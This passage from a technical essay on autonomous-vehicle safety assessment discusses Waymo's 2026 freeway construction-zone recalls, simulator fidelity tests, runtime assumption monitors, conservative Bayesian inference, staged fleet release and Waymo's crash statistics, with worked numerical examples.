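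Zhao and colleagues give new roads and roadworks as reasons the profile changes, and list estimating a changing profile as an open problem. Roadworks are difficult to account for because a closure may last only one night. Even if the yearly frequency of closures is accurate, a car cannot determine from it whether there is one on tonight's route.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In April and May 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area entered freeway lanes with active construction (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands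 of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July.

The problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo changed its operating conditions on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), that made 11 entries into closed lanes since 1 October. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, and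 Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. It filed another recall on 19 November, while still working on a remedy, and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

We cannot tell from these events how many closures Waymo's safety case assumed, or whether that number was wrong. The official account of the spring incidents, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns how the cars behaved once they reached a closure. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the earlier notation, this is a problem with the failure probability $\theta_i$ in a scenario category, not with the category's frequency $Op_i$.

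The number of entries per month depends on how far the cars drive on freeways, how many closures they meet per kilometre and how often they mishandle one. To tell which of the three caused an increase, an investigator would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly. The 11 entries may not be independent observations, since the three cars on 5 November entered the same construction zone. Waymo's published safety comparisons are based on crashes, but none of the entries led to a collision, so an operator who tracked only crashes would have missed them all.

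### Comparing the simulator with the road before release

Zhao and colleagues propose a test called risk estimation fidelity for deciding whether a simulator's failure rate is close enough to the real one. A simulator passes if

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta_s - \hat\theta_r| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\hat\theta_s$ is the failure rate estimated from simulated scenarios and $\hat\theta_r$ the rate estimated from road scenarios. The developer chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$ and the confidence level $1-\alpha$ in advance.

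Their worked example uses invented figures, with near misses as the failures, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a confidence level of 95%. The developer runs 500 road scenarios drawn from the operational profile and records 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25%. The standard errors are 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator, which combine to 0.88. Treating the difference as normally distributed around the observed gap of 1.15 points gives

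$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2 + 1.15}{0.88}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2 + 1.15}{0.88}\right) \approx 0.83$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since 83% is below 95%, the simulator fails.

The developer then doubles the number of simulated scenarios, gets 102 near misses in 4,000, and reaches 91%. Most of that improvement is luck, because the simulated near-miss rate happened to rise to 2.55%. If it had stayed at 2.25%, the result would have been only 84%, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. So the developer improves the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, and passes with just over 95%.

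After the simulator is certified, the developer runs 50,000 scenarios and gets 1,415 near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simulated rate is 2.69% to 2.98%. Widening this interval by the 2-point tolerance on each side gives 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. The confidence falls to 90%, because the simulation interval and the certification each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

The 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%. The interval from Zhao and colleagues' method contains all of that range and is about 60% wider. They suggest that their interval may be tighter on one side than one based on the road data alone. In this example, that is true only against a *95%* road interval, whose upper end is 4.99%, compared with 4.98% for theirs.

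Different figures would not make the procedure more precise than using the road data alone. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard error of the road estimate. Even if the road and simulation estimates agreed exactly and the developer had unlimited simulation runs, certifying the simulator at 95% would require a tolerance of at least $1.96\,\sigma_r$, whereas the 90% road-only interval extends just $1.645\,\sigma_r$ on each side. Dividing the permitted 10% error differently between the two steps can at best match the road-only interval. Zhao and colleagues recommend certifying a smaller tolerance, but that takes more road data, which would narrow the road-only interval too. All the procedure's information about the real failure rate comes from the road scenarios, so simulating more cannot make the estimate of that rate more precise.

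The test is more useful for rejecting a bad simulator than for confirming a good one, because a simulator can pass when its errors cancel out. Suppose the real near-miss rate is 2% on dry roads and 9% on wet ones, while the simulator gives 3% and 5%. If 20% of scenarios are wet, both overall rates are 3.4% and the simulator passes. In a city where half the scenarios are wet, the real rate is 5.5% and the simulator gives 4.0%. A developer who plans to use the simulator for a new mix of conditions therefore needs to compare it with road data for each condition separately.

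The example's tolerance would be meaningless for crashes. A car that crashes in one scenario in a million will almost certainly not crash in 500 road scenarios, so its road results would exactly match those from a simulator in which it can never crash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation breaks down for rare failures and that relative error often matters more in real safety cases. They also want a version that penalises missed hazards more than false ones, and warn that a simulator with the right failure rate may still produce failures very different from those on the road.

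The procedure also calls for the developer to modify a simulator that fails and test it again. If each attempt uses the same 500 road scenarios, a poor simulator has several chances to pass, and the developer may tune it to the peculiarities of those scenarios. Developers can avoid this by keeping some road scenarios back for a single final test.

### Monitoring the assumptions while the vehicle operates

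A mathematical proof that a vehicle is safe, like the earlier one for aircraft encounters, no longer guarantees safety once one of its assumptions fails. Repeating the proof on board for the new circumstances usually takes too much computation. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose monitoring the assumptions instead.

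The method has three steps. Engineers first find assumptions that are sufficient for safety. They can do this by dividing the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, attempting the proof for each box and keeping those where it succeeds. They then build a monitor for each assumption, which uses the vehicle's observations to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Finally, they combine these probabilities into a single level of confidence that the proof still applies. If this confidence drops too low, the vehicle can switch to a backup controller or request human help.

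Suppose a proof requires good tyre grip and low sensor noise, and the monitors give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. If the two assumptions are independent given the observations, the probability that both hold is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

Without assuming independence, the probability that all the assumptions hold could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90. The range widens with more assumptions. For ten assumptions that each hold with probability 0.95, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.60, but the true probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

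Ruchkin and colleagues also consider a weighted average. With equal weights, it gives 0.925 in the two-assumption example. This is too high, because the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed that of the less likely one. An average may still work well if the individual monitors tend to underestimate the probabilities. The researchers derive limits on the average calibration error of both methods, but they limit overconfidence only for the product.

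A monitor is calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds in 90% of the cases where the monitor reports 90% confidence. Because overconfidence is more dangerous than a false alarm, the researchers introduce a separate measure that counts only overconfidence. High confidence is hard to check because it takes about 30,000 independent cases without a violation to show, at the 95% level, that an assumption fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cases where the monitor reports 99.99%.

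Calibration also depends on the operational profile. Suppose grip is poor in 1% of situations, and wheel slip appears in 90% of those and in 5% of the rest. When the wheels slip, the probability that grip is good is about 85%. If poor grip becomes ten times as common, that probability falls to about 33%. A monitor calibrated in the milder conditions would still report 85%.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on an underwater vehicle and on the "mountain car", a standard control problem in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. Linking confidence in the proof to the actual chance of safety also requires that the model in the proof account for most of the system's safe behaviour and that violating the assumptions make failure likely. If the proof assumes position errors below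 5 cm but the vehicle can safely tolerate 20 cm, the monitor will raise many unnecessary alarms.

A monitor can respond only to the variables it measures. One that measures rain, light and tyre grip reports the same confidence whether the lane ahead is open or full of cones. More data cannot correct this, because both situations produce the same measurements. Engineers must identify the missing variable and add a way to measure it, so assumptions they have not noticed go unmonitored.

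In a model of motorway driving from Popov's 2026 talk, one in a million correctly detected hazards still leads to an accident because the safety mechanism fails. The model generates about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving, so the probability of an accident in that time is about 80%.

Monitors of this kind check whether an assumption holds at a given moment, not how often situations arise. A car could meet three times as many cut-ins as its developer assumed without triggering an alarm, as long as each stayed within the permitted range of speeds and gaps. The operator has to count the cut-ins to detect the difference.

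### Testing whether a scenario has become more common

Suppose a risk calculation assumes four lane closures per 1,000 km of motorway. In one month, a fleet drives 5,000 km and meets 31 closures instead of the 20 that this rate implies. If closures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of meeting at least 31 is

$$P(X \ge 31) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{30} \frac{e^{-20}\,20^k}{k!} \approx 0.013$$

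or 1.3%. This is fairly good evidence that closures have become more common.

The evidence is weaker if closures come in clusters. In the TNO cruise-control study described earlier, the error in the rate of braking scenarios was about twice what a Poisson distribution implies. If the same were true here, the probability of 31 or more closures would be about 12%. The calculation also treats the assumed rate as exact. If the developer had estimated it from a single earlier month with 20 closures in 5,000 km, the probability that at least 31 of the two months' 51 closures fell in the second month by chance would be about 8%.

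Repeating the test produces false alarms. An operator who checks 20 independent scenario categories every month, each with a 1.3% chance of a false alarm, has a 96% chance of at least one in a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes, especially in rare categories. For example, suppose a category normally occurs once a month on average and the operator investigates when it occurs four or more times in a month. The monthly chance of a false alarm is then 1.9%, but if the category's true rate triples, the test has only a 35% chance of detecting the increase in any one month.

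A change that is statistically clear may still have little effect on the risk. The 31 closures are 55% more than assumed. If closures account for 5% of the calculated risk, the total rises by less than 3%, but if they account for half, it rises by about 28%. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold for investigating the categories that contribute most.

### Recomputing the risk for each car

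Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, describes a way to update the risk as the mix of driving conditions changes. The method keeps a separate accident probability for each condition. Every car estimates its own mix of conditions from its own miles, but estimates the accident probabilities from the records of the whole fleet. The expected accident probability per mile is then

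$$E[\theta] = \sum_i \frac{a_i + N_i}{A + N} \cdot \frac{\alpha_i + r_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i + M_i}$$

The first fraction is the expected share of the car's miles in condition $i$. The car has driven $N_i$ of its $N$ miles in that condition, and the initial estimate of the share counts as a further $a_i$ miles out of $A$. The second fraction is the accident probability in condition $i$, based on $r_i$ accidents in $M_i$ fleet miles. The initial estimate of this probability counts as a further $\alpha_i$ accidents in $\alpha_i + \beta_i$ miles.

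In Popov's example, there are five conditions, and five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. One car is the one described near the beginning, whose risk estimate worsened after it drove 45 miles in the most dangerous condition. Popov plots full probability distributions, while the table gives the means that follow from the same inputs, in accidents per 1,000 miles. Every car starts with a mean of 2.29, and the most dangerous condition has an initial share of 10%.

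| Car | Miles in the most dangerous condition | Updated share of that condition | Mean using its own records | Mean using fleet records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.5% | 2.15 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.0% | 2.33 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 45 | 27.5% | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.0% | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 45 | 27.5% | 3.00 | 2.57 |

Sharing records lowers every estimate, because each is based on 500 accident-free miles instead of 100. Cars 3 and 5 still end up with higher estimates than they started with. Their means are almost the same because they spent equally long in the most dangerous condition, although Popov singles out car 3 as the pessimistic exception.

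The fleet's mean, calculated from its combined mix of conditions, is 2.45. If the limit were 2.5, the fleet would meet it, but cars 3 and 5 would exceed it. Popov suggests a manufacturer could then warn the owners of those cars instead of recalling the whole fleet.

In a second version of the example, car 3 has one accident in each of the two most dangerous of the conditions it drove through most. Its mean rises to 4.03 using its own records and 3.43 using the fleet's. The accidents also raise the fleet-based mean for car 1 from 1.89 to 2.19, although car 1 was not involved in them. The fleet's mean estimates for those two conditions are higher than the initial ones (7.0 accidents per 1,000 miles instead of 6.6, and 3.2 instead of 2.5), although Popov describes the fleet's estimates as more optimistic.

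The main model treats the accident probabilities in different conditions as independent, so an accident in rain does not affect the estimate for fog. That is doubtful if the same software fault could cause accidents in both. In an appendix, Popov links the five probabilities with a Gaussian copula. For the initial mix of conditions, a correlation of 0.9 raises the standard deviation of the overall accident probability from 0.80 to 1.61 per 1,000 miles but leaves the mean unchanged. A developer who ignores the correlation could be too confident that the risk is below a limit. Popov considers it premature to build correlation into the method, partly because it is unclear how to estimate it. The appendix also applies the copula only after updating each condition separately, so an accident in rain still does not change the estimate for fog.

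The method responds quickly in the example because the initial mix counts as only 100 miles. Suppose a car has already driven 100,000 miles, 10% of them in the most dangerous condition, and then drives 45% of its next 1,000 miles in that condition. The estimated share of miles in that condition rises only to 10.3%. An operator who wants to notice a hard winter would have to give older miles less weight, which would make the estimate noisier.

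Popov could not find accident databases detailed enough to test the method on real data. The method also requires each car to correctly identify the conditions it is driving in, since miles assigned to the wrong condition distort both the mix of conditions and the accident probabilities.

### What to do when a check fails

The quickest response is to stop operating in the conditions that caused the problem. Waymo did this, in effect narrowing the ODD, after some of its cars entered flooded streets. While it developed a permanent fix, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

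A restriction works only if the operator or the car can recognise the excluded conditions in time. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, but a road crew may close a lane at short notice. The three closed-lane entries on 9 November, after Waymo had limited its cars' exposure to closures, show why an operator should keep counting incidents after imposing a restriction.

The restriction also changes the operational profile. Engadget notes that losing access to freeways could significantly change the routes and length of Waymo's rides. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car crashes 0.5 times per million miles on freeways and 2 times per million miles on city streets. A trip with 10 freeway miles and 2 street miles has a crash probability of 9 in a million, but the same trip made over 13 miles of streets has a probability of 26 in a million. The operator therefore cannot assume that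 removing a hazard makes the whole service safer. Street crashes may well be less severe, so the comparison should include injuries as well as crashes.

The operator then needs data from the conditions in which the check failed. Waymo continued testing on freeways, but only with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

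That evidence may take a long time to collect. Suppose a car entered the closed lane at 1 in every 1,000 lane closures before the fix. Even if the fix did nothing, the car would have a 74% chance of getting through the next 300 closures without an entry. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower, the operator needs about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. The operator can stage some of them on a test track, provided they resemble closures on real roads.

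Finally, the developer recomputes the risk with the new frequencies and failure probabilities before lifting or relaxing the restriction. If the new data lie outside the ambiguity set, the developer also has to enlarge the set.

Popov's method allows the same calculation before a service opens in a new region. Given the accident-free fleet records above, the mean would be about 3.0 accidents per 1,000 miles in a region where cars drive 40% of their miles in the most dangerous condition and 15% in each of the others. This assumes that each condition is as dangerous in the new region as it was where the fleet drove, and that the software has not changed since the fleet collected its records. Rain, for example, may not be equally dangerous in Phoenix and Miami.

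Suppose this winter's records show that 2.5% of the icy-road vehicle's trips were on ice. The failure rate is then about 2.6 per million, above the regulator's limit of 2. The operator could get back under the limit by cancelling about a quarter of the icy trips, if it can tell before departure which trips will be icy.

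## Drawing cautious conclusions from operating experience

Recomputing the risk for a new mix of conditions requires a failure probability for every condition, and some conditions are too rare to have produced any failures. An operator can instead count failures across all trips, as in mile-based testing. A safe system fails so rarely that this count is often zero, and the assessor then has to decide how much a run without failures proves.

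### The 3/n rule

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of completing $n$ trips without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trips is about 5% when $np = 3$, where $p$ is the probability of failure on each trip. After $n$ failure-free trips, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/n$. One failure in $n$ trips raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

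US drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence describes only how hard the test would be for an unsafe system to pass. It is not the probability that the system is safe enough. Suppose developers submit 100 designs, of which 90 fail once in a million trips and 10 fail once in a billion. Each design then drives 3 million trips. About 4.5 of the worse designs and almost all of the 10 better ones get through without a failure, so nearly a third of the designs that pass are the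 worse kind.

The rule needs no model of the environment, but it assumes that future trips come from the same distribution as past ones. The icy-road vehicle has a 74% chance of completing 3 million dry summer trips without a failure. If it did, the rule would put its failure probability below one in a million, but in January and February it fails about six times per million trips. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer data to predict winter performance in this way, and add that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

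The vehicle has to stay the same too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. A developer who installs an update after 2 million trips has to start counting again, or show that the update made nothing worse.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer usually has some reason to trust a system before it enters service. Bayesian inference can combine that trust with the operating record, but it normally requires a prior, which is a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure probability. Few assessors could justify such a distribution, and when the record contains no failures, the details they invent can determine the result.

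In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the least favourable result over all priors consistent with those beliefs. This is similar to using an ambiguity set to find the worst case over distributions of the environment.

In the simplest version, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability $x$ is at most one in a billion, and wants to claim that it is at most one in 100 million. Let $G$ be the probability, before operation begins, that the claim is true and the system survives $n$ demands without failure. (A demand is one trip, mile or other unit of use.) Let $B$ be the probability that the claim is false and the system survives anyway. After $n$ failure-free demands, the confidence in the claim is

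$$\frac{G}{G+B}$$

The worst prior makes $G$ as small and $B$ as large as the assessor's belief allows. It places the 90% at exactly one in a billion, because a system that good is least likely to survive at the top of its permitted range. The other 10% could lie between one in a billion and one in 100 million, but then it would support the claim. The worst prior therefore places it above one in 100 million, and only just above, where a bad system has the best chance of surviving. After 100 million failure-free demands, the confidence is

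$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.1}}{0.9\,e^{-0.1} + 0.1\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.957$$

or 95.7%. After 300 million, it is about 99.3%. It passes 95% at about 83 million demands, while the 3/n rule needs 300 million for the same claim. With the US fatality rate as the target, and 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than that, Bishop and colleagues give 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 327 million demands, more than the 3/n rule requires. CBI protects against invented details in the prior, but it does not correct an exaggerated belief. If the assessor claims 90% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, the calculation gives 95.7% confidence after 100 million demands, when the justified figure is 71%.

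Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the initial confidence, including the record of similar systems, the verification of simple safety mechanisms and simulation. Confidence drawn from simulation depends on the simulated mix of traffic and weather, so an error in the assumed distribution can re-enter the analysis through the prior.

After a single failure, the worst prior moves the 90% to nearly perfect systems, because they would hardly ever have produced that failure. To limit this effect, the assessor in the 2020 paper states a lowest possible failure probability, for example one in a million billion, since even a car with perfect software can have a catastrophic tyre failure. With that floor and one failure, the assessor needs about 1.7 billion demands in total to reach 95%, compared with about 470 million under the classical rule. If the floor were zero, no number of further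 successes would be enough.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Operating logs often record that a system failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad examined how this missing detail affects a CBI result.

Their example is a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre proposed by an automated car's driving software and either allows it or intervenes. A false alarm is an unnecessary intervention, and a miss is a failure to intervene when the manoeuvre is dangerous. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor has two false alarms and two misses. The log covers one software version, driving at 10 to 15 m/s through city junctions with traffic lights on dry days.

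Labelling such a log takes work. If the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, later recordings show whether it was safe. If the monitor intervened, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.

The study proves four theorems, each giving the lowest confidence an assessor can have in the monitor's total error probability. The theorems differ in whether the log records error types and in whether the assessor states one lower limit for the total error probability or a separate limit for each type.

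Salako and Muhammad apply the theorems to an assessor who is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, and who wants 95% confidence in a slightly weaker claim. If the monitor makes no errors, all four theorems require the same number of decisions. The table shows how many more error-free decisions the assessor needs to regain 95% confidence if the first error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions.

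| What the assessor can rule out | Error type not recorded | Error type recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A total error probability below a floor | About 10 billion | No number is enough |
| A probability below a floor for each error type | About 10 billion | About 10 trillion |

An assessor without information about the error types would therefore declare the monitor acceptable again too soon, by a factor of at least a thousand, even after taking the worst case over every permitted prior.

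A simpler example with a fixed prior shows why. An assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a monitor is good and makes one error per million decisions, and a 10% chance that it is bad and makes ten. The monitor then makes one error in a million decisions. If that is all the assessor knows, the probability that the monitor is good rises to 99.99%. But suppose one in a thousand of a good monitor's errors is a false alarm, while all of a bad monitor's errors are. If the assessor learns from the log that the error was a false alarm, the probability that the monitor is good instead falls from 90% to 88%.

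The calculation without error types uses only the sum of the two error probabilities, so even the most pessimistic prior cannot make it reflect that a good monitor would be extremely unlikely to make this particular error. CBI guarantees the worst case for a given set of data and statistical model, and a more detailed log changes both. If the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never raise false alarms, a single false alarm permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

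When nobody recorded the error types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. Two errors of unknown type could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. This restores the guarantee, though the log may then support no confidence at all.

The same problem arises when logs omit driving conditions. In a comparison by Popov that the study cites, CBI that ignored operating conditions was sometimes more optimistic than a model that included them.

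The huge numbers in the table are illustrations, not requirements for a real car. Salako and Muhammad do not convert the monitor's errors into crashes per mile, and they assume that analysts label every error correctly.

### Failures that come in clusters

The four theorems assume that each decision is independent of the one before. To test how much this matters, the study replaces this assumption with a Markov model in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous decision was correct, a false alarm or a miss. The assessor also states how confident they are that the decisions are independent.

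In the case examined, the assessor wants to show that the monitor errs on at most 1% of decisions, and every decision so far has been correct. Assuming independence gives the most optimistic result. With any doubt about independence, confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero.

A very long run without errors can reduce confidence in a monitor, because it can suggest that the monitor has not yet operated in the conditions in which it fails, such as a week of fog. For example, a monitor that errs independently on one decision in 10,000 has only a 0.005% chance of making 100,000 correct decisions in a row. A monitor that errs on 2% of decisions overall, in bursts of about 20,000 errors separated by about a million correct decisions, has an 89% chance of doing so.

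The two models agreed for longer when the assessor was more confident in independence and in the monitor. An assessor can strengthen the case for independence by spreading the test over different routes, seasons and times of day, but not by driving more on the same route.

### Staged release

Companies usually start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how far the experience from each stage can support the next. They ask how much longer the fleet can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no accident caused by its self-driving functions, rather than what its lifetime accident rate is. They call this amount of operation the confidence horizon.

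In the basic version, the assessor has some confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If that confidence is 92%, the horizon for a 95% chance of no accident is about five times the accident-free operation so far. Let $u$ be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past period. The chance of getting through a future period five times as long is then

$$\frac{0.92 + 0.08\,u^6}{0.92 + 0.08\,u}$$

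The lowest value, about 95%, occurs when $u$ is about 0.7. A much worse fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a much milder one would probably not cause a failure within the horizon.

A growing fleet has a shorter horizon. If vehicles join at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. After one accident-free year, the fleet can cover six times its first-year distance in total, which it reaches $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ years from the start. The horizon is therefore about a year and a half, instead of five years for a fleet of constant size. In another example, quadrupling production in year five shortens the horizon from 7.2 to 4.5 years. A company can avoid such a drop by increasing production in smaller steps.

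The assumption that a system may be fault-free suits a simple vehicle in a mine or factory better than a robotaxi. For a robotaxi, Bishop and colleagues instead assume a very low accident rate, an approximation that works only during early testing. With 80% confidence in that rate and a required 90% chance of no accident, past operation can justify three times as much future operation. For example, one test car's accident-free month supports running three cars for the next month. An accident during this period would destroy the confidence needed for the expansion.

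The formula uses the number of trips but not where they happen. Suppose the icy-road vehicle completes a pilot of 100,000 trips without a failure in a city without ice, which it has a 99% chance of doing. The factor of three then permits 300,000 more trips. In the same city, these carry about a 3% risk of at least one failure, well within the permitted 10%. In a city where 3% of trips are icy, the risk is about 61%. The pilot's result was correct for its own city, but the pilot included no icy trips, so applying the factor of three to icy trips alone would permit none.

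An operator can reuse evidence from the old environment by showing that the new one is no more dangerous for the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to such moves, using whatever relationship the assessor can justify between the failure rates before and after the move. This helps a company that moves its cars to easier roads, but one that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city has to start again there with a small stage of deployment.

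### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has expanded in stages since opening its public robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault. The rates in the table are injury crashes per million miles.

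| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the miles driven by both vehicles are part of the human total. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would understate the human rate by almost half.

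US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes nationwide are missing from police records, and Waymo raises the human benchmark crash rate to compensate. The estimate may not fit every city. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

Finally, Waymo adjusts for where within each city its cars drive. If $h_j$ is the human crash rate in neighbourhood $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of Waymo's miles there, the benchmark is

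$$\sum_j w_j h_j$$

The weights come from recorded mileage rather than an assumed distribution. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so they average 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown should compare its crash rate with 4.8, the average human drivers would have with that mix.

The human and robotaxi data are not fully matched. Human mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The empty miles probably explain only part of the difference, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common.

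*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the US insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, found a similar overall result with a different method. The researchers read the official crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers excluded freeways but did not weight the human rate by neighbourhood, which may be one reason they found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

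### New cities and very rare events

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured people less often than human drivers on the same streets, but weaker evidence about other places. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations. Waymo was already operating in 15 US cities by late September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and none of the areas in its analysis has much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about how the cars handle the closed freeway lanes that led to the 2026 recalls.

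In the table, the human crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the five areas differ by a factor of less than two. It is encouraging that streets much more dangerous for human drivers have not been much more dangerous for Waymo's cars. But the reduction in crash rate ranges from 65% to 90% across the areas. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and about 59% of the avoided crashes, so the overall 82% depends on the mix of cities, and there is no reason to expect exactly that figure in Boston or Denver.

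Insurers have to set a price in a new city anyway. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, combines each city's own record with experience from elsewhere. In a simplified form of the model, the weight on the city's own record is

$$Z = \frac{N\tau^2}{N\tau^2 + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of crashes recorded there and $\tau$ measures how much crash rates differ between cities. A new city has no crashes on record, so its weight is zero and the estimate comes entirely from other places. Even in the four cities that Jang studied, with 648 crashes over 116 million miles, the weights were only 0.12 to 0.46.

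Jang also trained a model to judge which cities have similar roads and traffic, so that predictions for a new city can draw more on data from the cities most like it. The analysis suggests that about twelve cities with robotaxis would be needed to detect whether this improves the predictions. Until then, which cities count as similar remains largely an assumption.

Rare events are hard to assess even in cities where Waymo already operates. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but the expected number at the human rate in the same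 areas was only 1.1. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

The 3/n rule also applies to types of accident that nobody has seen yet, such as a collision caused by a fault that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions. A type of accident that never occurred in 271.3 million miles could happen up to 1.1 times per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, such an accident could happen as often as about once every five months.

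This bound assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Waymo pools many software releases to get enough miles, so its record describes the average of past versions. A release in use for only those three months would have about 50 million miles, and its bound would be about 6 per 100 million miles.

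## Stating and reviewing the assumptions in a safety case

A bound on a robotaxi's accident rate applies to particular cars, roads and dates, but a reader who sees only the number may apply it more widely. A safety case should therefore state next to each figure what was assumed about the environment, in a form that a reviewer can challenge.

### Rewriting a bare claim

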